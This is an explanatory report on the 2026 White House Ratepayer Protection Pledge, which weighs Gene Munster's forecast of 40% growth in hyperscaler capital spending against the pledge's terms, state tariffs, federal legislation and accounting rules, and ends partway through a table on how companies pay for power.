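# Investor expectations of higher AI capital spending after the 2026 White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge

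## What the companies promised and how investors measure their spending

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a voluntary agreement in which seven American technology companies promised to pay for the electricity their data centers need. Their representatives signed it at the White House on 4 March 2026. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists the signatories as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Data centers are large buildings full of computers that run cloud services and artificial intelligence. Some of the newest draw as much power as a large city, and many Americans feared they would pay for it through their electricity bills.

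For shareholders, the pledge raised the question of whether technology companies would spend more than investors expected if they had to pay for their own power. The technology investor Gene Munster (2026) predicted the same day that they would, forecasting that capital spending by the largest companies would grow by 40% in 2027 rather than the 14% that analysts expected. Whether higher spending follows from the pledge depends on exactly what the companies promised and what investors count as capital spending.

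Four of the seven signatories, Amazon, Google (owned by Alphabet), Microsoft and Meta, are the main hyperscalers, meaning companies that run very large data centers for cloud computing and AI. Munster's forecast covers these four. Oracle also rents out computing power. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develop AI models, and neither was publicly traded when the pledge was signed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was not among the seven, although it had published its own commitment on 11 February, as Power Magazine reported in *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*.

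### The five commitments

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five numbered commitments, and the first three are the expensive ones.

Under the first, companies will "build, bring, or buy" the new power supply that their new demand requires, and will pay its full cost. The supply has to come from "new or otherwise additive power plants", because a company that outbids other customers for an existing plant's output leaves less power for everyone else and can push prices up. The text doesn't define "additive", but a closed plant that returns to service would presumably qualify, such as the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, which Google plans to help restart. Where possible, companies will also add capacity beyond their own needs.

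Companies can meet this commitment by buying power as well as by building plants, though this is easy to miss in President Donald Trump's descriptions of it. In the White House (2026) transcript of the State of the Union address, Trump told the companies that "they can build their own plant" and would produce their own electricity. At the signing, in the White House's *Remarks During a Roundtable Discussion on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), he first described a promise to "provide or pay for" all the power, then said that the companies were "not going to be taking from the grid". Only "provide or pay for" matches the pledge's text. A company keeps the pledge in full if it signs a long contract for the output of somebody else's new wind farm or gas plant and takes the electricity through the ordinary grid.

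Companies were already using both routes, building their own power supply and buying it from others. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of Musk's SpaceX, spoke for xAI at the event and committed it to develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main supply for its supercomputer, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*. Microsoft had contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new supply in the central US grid region known as MISO, more than double what it consumed there. The difference matters a good deal to the forecast because a power plant that a company builds for itself counts as capital spending, while electricity it buys usually counts as a running cost.

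The second commitment requires the signatories to pay for all the new delivery infrastructure that their data centers need, including "adequate network upgrade costs". A very large customer often needs new substations and high-voltage lines, and its arrival can force work elsewhere on the network too. In many places utilities would otherwise recover these costs through existing customers' regulated rates, as Power Magazine explained. The word "adequate" leaves room for argument about how much of a new line's cost to attribute to the data center, since the line usually serves other customers as well.

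The third is about who bears the risk when plans change. Companies will negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and will pay those rates for the power and infrastructure brought online for them "whether they use the electricity or not". This is usually called a take-or-pay term. Suppose a utility builds 1,000 megawatts of generation for a data center that ends up drawing only 600. Under take-or-pay, the technology company keeps paying for the full 1,000. If it paid only for the electricity it used, the utility would look to its other customers to cover the cost of the idle 400.

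On 6 March, two days after the signing, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts, partly because OpenAI's forecasts of its own demand had changed. Meta was in talks to lease the expansion site, so another customer may replace them, but a utility cannot count on that. Take-or-pay gives the technology company a fixed cost in place of one that would have fallen if it used less.

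The other two commitments are cheaper. Companies will hire and train people where they build, and they will coordinate with grid operators and, whenever possible, offer their backup generators when power is scarce.

The text of the pledge contains no sum of money, number of megawatts or deadline. The presidential proclamation of the same day, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), has stronger language (the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not raise household electricity costs) but no figures either. An analyst adding the pledge to a spending forecast would therefore have had to work out the amount from other evidence.

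### Why the White House wanted a pledge

Household electricity had become more expensive. The US Energy Information Administration, or EIA (2026), put the average residential price at 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and 17.2 cents in 2025, and forecast 18.2 cents for 2026. That two-year rise would add about $15 a month to the bill of a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month. In February 2026, the month of the State of the Union address, the price was 7.4% higher than a year earlier, according to EUCI's *Electric prices jump 9% year over year*.

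Electricity bills have risen by more than the average in some electorally important places. Residential bills in Ohio grew by more than 20% in two years, as Reuters reported in *Power bills and data centers cast rare spotlight on utilities in US midterms* (2026). Ohio, Michigan and Pennsylvania are political battlegrounds with many new data centers. In competitive House districts held by Republicans, September bills rose by a median of 21% between 2024 and 2026, according to Heatmap's *The Battleground Districts Where Electricity Bills Have Surged the Most* (2026).

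Opposition to rising power prices was a key factor in Democratic wins in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025, according to Boak and Daly's *Trump admits the hyperscalers 'need some PR help'* (Associated Press, 2026). In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill won the governorship on a promise to freeze utility bills. The results were a warning to Republicans before the November 2026 midterms. Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February, eight days before the signing, and acknowledged that many Americans worried about the effect of AI data centers on their bills. At the signing, he said the companies "need some PR help" because people expected prices to rise wherever a data center opened, and that some communities had turned projects away. Several experts told Axios, in *Future of Energy* (2026), that the pledge was more about appearances than major change. In July,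 the administration extended the pledge to governors, utilities and developers.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called data centers a "massive force to reduce the price of electricity," while many campaign advertisements claimed the opposite. *Data Centers and Electricity Prices* (McDonald, 2026) examines this disagreement. One argument for Wright's view is that a large new customer can share the grid's fixed costs with everyone else. A February 2026 analysis by the consultancy Charles River Associates, summarized by Power Magazine, found that average household rates had roughly tracked inflation over five years, and that wildfire spending and swings in wholesale markets explained the steepest increases in California and the Northeast. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade group of investor-owned utilities, commissioned the analysis, and utilities have an interest in welcoming large new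 customers. Reuters noted that electricity prices had risen faster than those of other goods and services since 2024.

Even the utilities' own study made an exception for PJM, the company that runs the grid across 13 mid-Atlantic and neighboring states. Power plants there earn a "capacity price" for promising to be available when demand peaks. Forecasts of data center demand helped push that price up by 833% in one year and another 22% the next. Under PJM's rules, every customer in a zone pays the same capacity price, so PJM cannot charge the increase only to the data centers that contributed to it. Utilities that own no power plants generally pass the price directly on to households. The pledge is meant to keep this kind of cost off household bills.

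By Trump's account, the companies had their own reason to sign. He said they wanted to build power plants because "otherwise, they couldn't build" data centers, and that the old grid could not double its supply in a matter of months or years. Trump was promoting an idea he favored, but if he was even partly right, companies short of electricity would have paid for new supply even without the pledge. Higher spending after March 2026 would therefore not by itself be evidence that the pledge caused it.

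### The measures that investors use

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power plants. The company subtracts this spending from its profit gradually, over the useful life of the asset. If Microsoft bought $10 billion of servers and expected them to last five years, it would subtract about $2 billion from its profit in each of those years.

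An operating expense, such as a data center's electricity bill, counts against profit in the period in which it arises. The industry measures a data center's size by the power it can draw at any moment, in gigawatts. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, and the same unit measures what a power plant can produce. The White House fact sheet equates 17,000 megawatts with the needs of 12.75 million homes, so one gigawatt is enough for about 750,000 homes and xAI's promised 1.2 gigawatts is enough for 900,000. A data center that drew one gigawatt around the clock would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours in a year. At the average industrial price of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in February 2026, by EUCI's figures, that electricity would cost nearly $800 million, all of it counted as an operating expense rather than capex.

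Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. The company can use it for dividends, share buybacks, debt repayment or savings. A company with $150 billion of cash from operations and $120 billion of capex has $30 billion of free cash flow. If capex rises by one sixth, to $140 billion, and nothing else changes, free cash flow falls by two thirds, to $10 billion. This is partly why investors in the hyperscalers watch capex so closely. Higher capex affects profit much more slowly, because companies deduct most of the cost over the following years.

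Investors use two kinds of forecast. Guidance is a company's own forecast. During 2026, for example, Alphabet guided to capex of as much as $190 billion for the year and a "significantly" higher figure for 2027. The consensus, also called "the Street", is the average of the forecasts that analysts at banks and brokers publish. The 14% growth that Munster disputed was a consensus figure. Analysts rely heavily on guidance, and when a company has given only a vague indication for a distant year, they tend to forecast cautiously and revise later.

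A gap between one investor's forecast and the consensus matters because share prices already reflect what most investors expect. If everyone expects hyperscalers to spend $500 billion next year, the share prices of chip makers and turbine makers already reflect the resulting sales. If hyperscalers spend $600 billion instead, the extra $100 billion is revenue that those prices did not reflect, and they are likely to rise. An investor who predicted the higher spending could have bought the shares beforehand.

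For the companies doing the spending, the same surprise reduces free cash flow by $100 billion in the first year and lowers reported profit for years afterwards. Their shares may therefore fall instead, unless investors believe the new data centers will earn more than they cost.

However, the consensus is an imperfect record of what investors believe. Analysts revise their published numbers at intervals, often after quarterly results, and fund managers may privately expect more spending long before the average moves. An investor who relies on a forecast far above the consensus can then be right and still earn little, because the shares have already risen. Where the extra money goes also matters. Spending on power benefits the makers of turbines and electrical equipment and the owners of power plants, but not chip makers. When a hyperscaler buys its electricity under contract, much of that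 spending never appears in the capex figure that Munster was forecasting.

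## Gene Munster's forecast and its arithmetic

Gene Munster is a managing partner and co-founder of Deepwater Asset Management, which invests in technology companies. The firm says its business in public shares is finding "persistent growth" that markets have mispriced. Such a firm does well when other investors underestimate a growing industry and later correct themselves, so Munster has a financial interest in persuading people that AI spending will beat expectations. He has argued for AI shares in both good and bad markets. On 27 November 2026, when Nvidia's shares had fallen 30% in a month, he told CNBC that anyone with "the strength to own" AI stocks would be "more than rewarded a year from now" (Lange, 2026, *Gene Munster Says AI Stock Owners "Will Be More Than Rewarded"*). His interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, and anyone can check it because he attached a number and a year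 to it.

Munster was already optimistic before the pledge. Finviz reported that on 10 February 2026 he wrote that AI was in its second inning (a baseball game has nine), although a year earlier he had thought it was in the third. An investor who believed the AI boom had so far left to run would probably have forecast high capex for 2027 with or without the pledge.

### The argument for 40%

Munster published the forecast on 4 March in a social media post of a few lines. He estimated that capex at the largest technology companies would grow about 65% in 2026, after growing 70% in 2025. For 2027, Wall Street expected 14% growth and he expected 40%. He listed the consensus for each company: 13% for Google, 6% for Amazon, 13% for Meta and 19% for Microsoft. He gave no figures of his own for the individual companies and no calculation behind the 40%.

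Munster credited the pledge only "in part". His forecast differed from the consensus by 26 percentage points, and he didn't say how many of those points he attributed to the pledge.

His argument has five premises. He stated the first four in the post and implied the fifth by claiming that Wall Street's figure was too low.

1. Technology companies will accept the cost of new power.
2. Competition in AI is moving from silicon, meaning chips, to power.
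3. The cost of the power will appear as capex.
4. The higher spending will last for years.
5. Analysts have not yet counted it.

Munster wrote that "Tech is happy to pay for power", and he was probably right, since Microsoft had already contracted for gigawatts of new supply in the central United States. But companies that were happy to pay would have done so without signing the pledge, which is evidence against the pledge as a cause of higher spending.

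The idea that power is replacing chips as what companies compete for also appears in a 2026 interview with Munster and the investor Doug Clinton, *He Predicted the AI Bubble in 2023*. According to the interview's published summary, AI is a way of converting electricity into intelligence, and investors underrate the resulting demand for power. Companies could compete more for power than for chips while still spending most of their money on chips. A company may fall behind because it lacks a $2 billion power plant, even if it spends ten times as much on the computers the plant would run. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* estimates that hyperscalers used to divide their capex about equally between equipment and facilities, and that the 2026 split is closer to 66% for silicon and 34% for everything else. By that estimate, spending was shifting toward chips in the same year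 that Munster described competition shifting away from them.

Munster then wrote that the cost "will translate to higher capex for longer". This holds for power plants companies build themselves, but mostly not for electricity they buy under contract.

The forecast is for growth in a single year, so spending that lasts "for longer" does little to support it. Suppose the pledge led the four companies to spend an extra $40 billion on power plants every year from 2027. That would add about six percentage points to growth in 2027, on a base of $640 billion. It would add nothing to growth in 2028, since the $40 billion would already be in the previous year's figure. And if a company spreads a $10 billion project over five years, only about $2 billion of it falls in 2027, so the longer a given commitment is spread out, the less of it helps to explain the 40%.

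By 4 March, few analysts can have raised their forecasts much because of the pledge, which was eight days old and named no sum. But they start from company guidance, which already includes the power projects that each company has planned. They could have missed only spending that the companies had not planned before signing.

### From percentages to dollars

Early in 2026, the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion that year. Amazon planned $200 billion, Google about $180 billion and Meta about $125 billion, according to LPL Financial's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name*. Microsoft's calendar-year spending is harder to estimate because its financial year ends in June. LPL Financial put it at about $105 billion for the year to June 2026, but spending was rising quickly, and the $640 billion total leaves about $135 billion for Microsoft in calendar 2026. That figure is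 plausible, since Microsoft spent $39 billion in a single quarter reported in the autumn, according to Lange.

The 14% growth analysts expected would raise the four companies' spending from $640 billion to $730 billion in 2027. Munster's forecast of 40% growth would raise it to $896 billion, about $166 billion more.

The gap is always 26% of the 2026 figure, so it doesn't depend much on the exact starting point. *Microsoft and Meta earnings previews* (Otto, 2026) gave a consensus of $622 billion for 2026, up 64% from $379 billion in 2025, which agrees with Munster's "about 65%". The gap on this base is $162 billion.

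His consensus figures are less tidy. Applying the growth rate he listed for each company to that company's 2026 plan gives the following result.

| Company | 2026 capex | Consensus growth for 2027 | Added spending in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | 6% | $12 billion |
| Google | $180 billion | 13% | $23 billion |
| Meta | $125 billion | 13% | $16 billion |
| Microsoft | $135 billion | 19% | $26 billion |
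| All four | $640 billion | 12% | $77 billion |

The total grows by 12%, not 14%. A simple average of the four rates, which ignores the companies' sizes, is just under 13%. Only Microsoft's rate is above 14%, and Microsoft would have to spend about $380 billion in 2026 for the weighted average to reach 14%. The 14% must therefore come from different data. Munster may have included a fifth company with faster growth, such as Oracle, or mixed Microsoft's financial year with the other companies' calendar years. If Wall Street expected 12% growth from these four companies, its forecast for 2027 was about $717 billion and the gap was $179 billion.

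The 14% still fairly reflects what analysts expected at the time. In late January, Bank of America forecast that cloud and AI capex would rise 15%, from $641 billion in 2026 to $739 billion in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Its 2026 figure was only 36% above 2025, which implies a larger 2025 base than Otto's, presumably because it covers more companies.

Munster's forecast of 40% growth equals $896 billion only if the 2026 figure is $640 billion, and that figure soon rose. Stocktwits' *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics* reported that the four companies' guidance for 2026 totaled as much as $725 billion by the end of April, almost as much as analysts had expected for 2027 when Munster wrote. From $725 billion, spending would need to grow only 24% to reach $896 billion, so Munster's dollar figure could prove right even if growth falls well short of 40%.

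By June, analysts' consensus forecast for 2027 capital spending was about $920 billion, according to a Goldman Sachs note summarized in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽* (龙, 2026). That exceeded the sum implied by Munster's March forecast, but analysts still expected growth of only 22%.

Munster kept the percentage in a 24 July post about the chip maker Intel, writing that he expected hyperscalers to raise capex "by 40% plus" in 2027. By then, company guidance for 2026 had reached about $732 billion, according to the investment research firm I/O Fund (2026). Growth of 40% from there would bring 2027 capex to about $1,025 billion, nearly $130 billion more than the same percentage had implied in March. Munster did not mention power or the pledge in the post.

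### Analysts' habit of forecasting too little

Analysts had reason to expect slower growth in 2027, because spending had already risen by 70% and then about 65%, and few companies can keep that up from a base of hundreds of billions of dollars. An analyst discussing Amazon's $200 billion plan said in a Dailymotion video that 2026 would be "the peak CapEx growth", with smaller increases afterwards.

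However, analysts had wrongly expected a slowdown before. On 29 October 2025, Munster listed Wall Street's forecasts for capital spending growth in 2026 as about 40% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 13% for Google and 10% for Amazon. Within about four months, Amazon had announced an increase of about 55% and Meta one of 79%. Munster had guessed 60% for Meta on the same October day, which was closer than the consensus but still too low.

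Wall Street's forecast was too low by 45 percentage points for Amazon and by nearly 40 for Meta. Both errors were larger than the 26-point error Munster predicted for 2027, and both were known before anyone signed the pledge.

Other investors have also found that analysts underestimated AI capital spending. Barton, in *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, found that the consensus forecast for hyperscaler capex in 2026 had risen to about $518 billion, 65% above the forecast at the start of 2025. I/O Fund calculated that actual spending exceeded early forecasts by roughly 25% in 2024 and 62% in 2025. Both invest in or promote AI shares and have reason to stress how often the sceptics were wrong, but Wells Fargo's analysts described much the same pattern to clients in January, according to Fortune.

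This record of underestimation can account for the whole gap between Munster's forecast and the analysts'. His $896 billion is 23% above the $730 billion they expected. If they had underestimated 2027 spending by 25%, as they did in 2024, the smaller of the two errors that I/O Fund measured, actual spending would be about $912 billion. An investor who had not heard of the pledge could have reached Munster's forecast in March by assuming that analysts would underestimate spending again.

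The companies also didn't point to power when they raised their plans. In April, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company expected 2027 capex to "significantly increase", and linked this to demand for AI computing and growth in its cloud business (Fortune, 2026). Her explanation suggests that power was not the main reason, but it doesn't rule out a contribution, since companies prefer to tell shareholders about growing demand than about growing costs.

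### How much spending the pledge would have to cause

To explain half of the gap, the pledge would have to raise the four companies' 2027 capex by $83 billion; to explain a tenth, by about $17 billion. If new generation costs roughly $2.5 billion per gigawatt, $83 billion would pay for about 33 gigawatts, enough for about 25 million homes.

Much of what companies spend on power after the pledge would not count toward these sums. Some of it they would have spent anyway. Some they will pay to other firms for electricity. Some will fall in 2028 or later. The pledge's contribution to 2027 capex is roughly a product of four numbers:

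*Contribution = cost of new power projects × share that the pledge caused × share that the companies build and own × share that they spend in 2027*

Suppose, for illustration, that the four companies commit to $200 billion of new power projects. If they would have undertaken half of these without the pledge, the pledge accounts for $100 billion. If they build and own 40% of that and buy the rest through contracts, $40 billion can count as capex. If a quarter of the construction cost falls in 2027, the pledge adds $10 billion to that year's capex, or 6% of Munster's gap. With the same fractions, explaining half of the gap would take $1.66 trillion of new power projects, more than two and a half times everything the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

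Under more generous assumptions, $166 billion of projects would be enough to explain half of the gap. This assumes that the pledge caused all of the new projects, that the companies owned them all, and that half of the cost fell in 2027. The dispute is therefore mostly about these fractions, above all the share of the spending that the companies would have undertaken without signing.

Even spending that passes all these tests raises total capex only if the companies don't cut something else to pay for it. If a company with a fixed budget of $200 billion spends $5 billion more on power plants, it has $5 billion less for chips, and its capex stays the same.

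The pledge could also raise capex by more than the cost of the power itself, though Munster doesn't make this argument in his post. Companies can't use chips without electricity. If paying for new supply let a company open a data center in 2027 instead of 2029, it would also buy the chips two years earlier, and the chips cost far more than the power plant. This could help explain the forecast only if the pledge brought extra power into service by about the end of 2027, less than two years after the signing.

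## Whether the pledge created a new obligation

Munster's argument holds only if the signatories accepted costs on 4 March that they would otherwise have avoided. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen doubted that they would, calling such pledges "both non-binding and not new" in a note that Axios quoted six days before the signing. A non-binding pledge can still change what companies spend, because they often keep promises that no court would enforce. For a spending forecast, "not new" is the more serious criticism, because companies had probably already planned for costs they had accepted before the pledge.

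### Enforcement

The pledge is not part of any statute or regulation and has no legal force. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, a law firm's analysis, describes enforcement as mainly reputational and political. If a signatory left a utility's other customers to pay $50 million toward a power line for its data center, the pledge would not entitle those customers to sue for the money or allow the White House to fine the company. Trump could criticize the company publicly, which would matter to a firm that depends on federal permits and contracts, but he would first have to show that it had broken the pledge.

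It would be difficult to show that the pledge created a new obligation because its main terms are loose. According to Perkins Coie, existing contracts with power plants already under construction might count as new supply. A company could then keep part of its promise with deals it signed in 2025, before the pledge existed.

Grid costs are just as hard to determine. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) examines Google's deal with the utility AES Indiana. An expert told Paullin that local grid projects are fairly easy to trace to one data center, but that it is harder to tell who benefits from regional upgrades. If a $500 million line relieves congestion across three states, Google could say its fair share is $50 million and a consumer group could say $300 million, and neither would be contradicting the pledge.

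The companies also can't arrange separate rates on their own, even if they want to pay more. A utility has to propose the rate, and a state utility commission has to approve it. These commissions approve what utilities charge all their retail customers, including data centers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees high-voltage transmission and wholesale power markets, but it does not regulate retail sales, as TechInformed noted.

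### What the companies had promised earlier

Seven weeks before the pledge was signed, Microsoft had offered to cover its data centers' electricity costs. On 13 January 2026, it backed a Wisconsin rate for "Very Large Customers" that would make data centers pay for the electricity they require, and suggested it as a model for other states. Microsoft also said it would ask utilities and commissions to set its rates "high enough" to cover the cost of adding and using power.

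OpenAI followed on 20 January with its Stargate Community plan, which Perkins Coie lists among the commitments that preceded the pledge. Anthropic made its own promise in February and didn't sign the pledge in March, so companies were making such promises without the White House pledge.

These dates weaken the case that the pledge changed anything, but they cover only two of the seven signatories. Axios also counted Amazon among the companies making promises about power. There is less evidence of earlier commitments by Google, Meta, Oracle and xAI, and the pledge may have committed some of them to more than they had previously offered.

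Political pressure may have partly prompted the January promises. That month, the administration and the governors of the PJM states urged PJM to change how it handles large new customers. A company that expected Washington to demand payment had good reason to volunteer first. If that is what happened, the White House did increase what companies were willing to pay, but before March, and analysts could have learned of the change before Munster made his forecast.

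### What states already required

Brian Janous of Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which develops data center sites, argued that power market rules already make large customers pay their fair share. Regulators generally try to assign each cost to the customers who cause it, a principle known as cost causation. If they always succeeded, the pledge would be redundant.

Before the pledge, other electricity customers paid some of the cost of supplying data centers. Hitchcock (2026), in *Unpacking President Trump's Directive to Big Tech*, cites research by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, on transmission projects that deliver power to data centers. In 2024, these projects added $4.3 billion to the costs of electricity customers in seven states, including Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Signatories that took over costs like these would be taking on a new expense. But $4.3 billion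 is less than 3% of the $166 billion by which Munster's forecast exceeded the consensus.

States had begun to shift such costs well before the pledge, mainly through large-load tariffs, which are approved schedules of utility prices and conditions for customers above a certain size. By December 2025, at least 65 of these tariffs were in place or under consideration across 34 states, according to Hitchcock. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the number had grown sharply since early 2025. The tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees and ramp schedules, according to Martucci (2026). A ramp schedule sets how quickly a new customer's reserved power rises to its full level.

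In a hypothetical example of such a tariff, a technology company reserves 500 megawatts for a new data center. The utility charges $20 a month for each kilowatt reserved, to cover power plants and lines, and bills separately for electricity. The full charge for 500,000 kilowatts is $10 million a month, or $120 million a year.

The tariff requires the data center to pay at least 80% of the full charge, or $96 million a year, for 12 years. If demand for AI is lower than expected and the data center draws only 300 megawatts, a charge based on use would bring the utility $72 million a year. Under the tariff, the utility receives $96 million, so its other customers have $24 million less to cover.

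The company can leave early if it pays an exit fee of three years' minimum payments, or $288 million. It also provides collateral worth one year's minimum payments, as cash or a bank guarantee, before the utility starts to build. The collateral gives the utility something to collect if the company goes bankrupt and can't pay the fee.

| Term | Illustrative tariff | What the pledge adds |
|---|---|---|
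| Minimum payment | $96 million a year | Up to $24 million a year more |
| Contract length | 12 years | No set length |
| Exit fee | $288 million | No set fee |
| Collateral | $96 million | None |
| New power supply | None required | Enough for the data center's new demand |

The pledge's take-or-pay promise covers all the power and infrastructure that a utility brings online for the company, so on a strict reading the company owes the full $120 million, even if it draws only 300 megawatts. That is $24 million more than the tariff requires. The four companies would need nearly 3,500 such data centers for these extra payments to account for half of Munster's gap. The utility can enforce only the tariff's $96 million unless the company also signs a contract for the rest.

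The pledge's larger addition is in the last row. A tariff like this one requires the customer to pay for its reserved capacity, but not to find a new power plant. Some states are exploring rules under which large customers bring their own generation, and where no such rule exists, the pledge goes further than state policy. This part of the pledge could substantially raise spending by a company that had intended to rely on existing plants, but it would change little for companies that already needed new plants to open their data centers.

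### Influence on regulators

Rob Gramlich, founder of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Axios that the pledge was a "big bully pulpit" that could influence state regulators even without an implementation plan or "regulatory teeth". More than a dozen states had changed their rules in recent years to make data center developers pay more of their electricity costs. Others were considering it, and a public promise by the largest customers could affect those debates.

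This is plausible because parties in rate cases argue from evidence. If a signatory told a commission that households should share the cost of its substation, a consumer advocate could cite the pledge the company had signed. Perkins Coie expected the pledge to become a benchmark for companies that hadn't signed as well. A commission could then turn the voluntary promise into a binding rate for every data center in its state.

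Not every regulator moved toward higher charges. On 12 March, eight days after the signing, the Texas utility commission proposed rules that would lower connection fees for large customers but require them to show that their sites were ready. Its staff had presumably done most of the work before the pledge, so the proposal provides little evidence about the pledge's later influence. It does show that states were also trying to connect data centers faster, which can conflict with charging them more.

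The administration widened the pledge on 23 July. *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reported that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. By mid-September the pledge had more than 300 signatories, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

The expansion brought in utilities, governors and developers who could help carry out the promises. Utilities such as Duke Energy and Southern Company can propose separate rates, and governors can press their states to adopt them. Technology companies lease many data centers from developers such as Equinix and Digital Realty, and Hitchcock had questioned how far the technology companies' own promises applied to such firms. Equinix and Digital Realty signed the pledge themselves in July.

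But the wider pledge was still nonbinding, and the 23 governors who joined it were all Republicans. The strongest state measures that Boak and Daly described did not depend on the pledge. In May, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida signed a law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households and small businesses. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on building large data centers. Dozens of legislatures or commissions had moved to make data centers pay for power plants or transmission upgrades, continuing a trend under way in 2025.

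The industry's behavior in California suggests that it treats a voluntary promise differently from a law. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, told the Associated Press that technology companies that had signed the pledge were opposing state efforts to force them "to deliver on their promises". Boak and Daly's article included no response from the companies.

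Freedman's charge is partly persuasive. A company that intends to pay its costs loses little when a law requires it to. Opposing such a law suggests that the company expects it to cost more than the pledge as the company reads it, or wants to remain free to change its mind. But a company may also oppose a bill whose aim it shares because it objects to the definitions, the deadlines or the way the bill divides the cost of a regional power line.

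### From pledge to federal law

Congress first tried to write part of the pledge into law through the Ratepayer Protection Act. The bill would have amended the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 to create a federal standard under which large customers pay for the grid upgrades they need. States would have had to consider the standard but could have rejected it.

A House committee narrowed the Ratepayer Protection Act from all very large electricity users to data centers, then approved it 52–0. In July, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reported that steelmakers had since dropped their objections, while the data center industry opposed late changes to the bill. The House passed it 417–3 on 16 September.

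The vote was nearly unanimous partly because the bill required little. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, told Roll Call that the bill was useful as an expression of support for state and local efforts but would have limited direct effect. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought it would "largely reinforce" a shift that states had already begun (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

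The bill failed in the Senate and did not become law. *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions* (Jones, 2026) reports that an objection blocked it on 17 September, and that a motion to advance it on 30 September won 57 votes to 43, three short of the 60 it needed. All the Republicans and four Democrats voted to advance it, but most Democrats opposed it, arguing that it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026).

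A stronger measure, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), did become law. It was written to speed up permits for energy projects. On the day of the failed vote, the Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse appeared with two Republicans to promote it. The Senate passed the bill on 19 November and the House on 1 December, by 249 votes to 176 (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). Trump signed it on 3 December.

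BAAJA requires utilities to charge data centers more for using the high-voltage transmission grid and use the extra money to lower other customers' transmission charges. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Gramlich's firm, estimated that these provisions could collect $55 billion from data centers, $35 billion more than they might otherwise pay. The estimate dates from early November, before the Senate passed the bill, so the final sum may differ.

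Eight months after the companies promised to pay for the grid infrastructure they needed, Gramlich's firm still expected, in its white paper's baseline, that data centers would pay only $20 billion of the $55 billion under existing policy. This suggests that the pledge alone had not settled who pays for transmission, although the calculation concerns pricing rules and may leave out voluntary payments.

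Supporters described the new law more broadly. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that anyone developing a data center has "got to develop power to supply it" and must bring capital upfront, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). That would make the pledge's promise of new supply compulsory. The white paper describes a narrower federal requirement of higher transmission charges, and says states may choose to adopt further protections. Whitehouse said the law would cover existing data centers as well as future ones, whereas the pledge concerns new demand. The law also applies to companies that never signed the pledge.

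The pledge may have helped BAAJA pass, because the administration and the technology companies would have found it awkward to oppose a principle they had publicly endorsed. But voters' anger over data centers gave Congress a separate reason to act, and federal regulators were already working on the issue before the pledge. In October 2025, the Energy Department directed FERC to address how large customers connect to the grid. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to propose changes.

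BAAJA creates the kind of obligation that the pledge lacked, but it came nine months after Munster's forecast and can explain little of the gap. Even if all of the extra $35 billion were paid in 2027, it would equal only about a fifth of the $166 billion. Companies would also pay it mostly as charges for service, which are usually operating expenses, and much of it will probably come after 2027. The law gives FERC a large new workload, and McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, says the main question is how the commission will prioritize it.

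The law's effect on permits could matter more for capital spending. Faster approval of power lines, gas pipelines and solar farms could lead companies to buy chips sooner, even if they paid no more for electricity.

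## How paying for power enters company accounts

Munster expected the cost of new power to raise capex. Under US accounting rules, whether it does depends on who builds and controls the power plant. A technology company can pay the full cost of a plant's electricity for 20 years without reporting any capex.

The pledge doesn't specify whether the new power should come from plants at the data center, ordinary power purchase agreements or purely financial ones, according to *7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott. Companies have six main ways to pay for the power, and only building and owning a plant reliably counts as capex.

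| How the company pays | Who funds construction | When the company pays | Where the cost usually appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the plant | The company itself | During construction | Capex, then depreciation |
| Power purchase agreement | The plant's owner | As electricity arrives | Operating expense, with any fixed minimum disclosed as a purchase commitment |
| Contract that counts as a lease | The plant's owner | Over the lease | Lease asset and debt, which some companies include in capex |
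| Special utility rate | The utility or its suppliers | Monthly, once service begins | Operating expense, with any fixed minimum disclosed as a purchase commitment |
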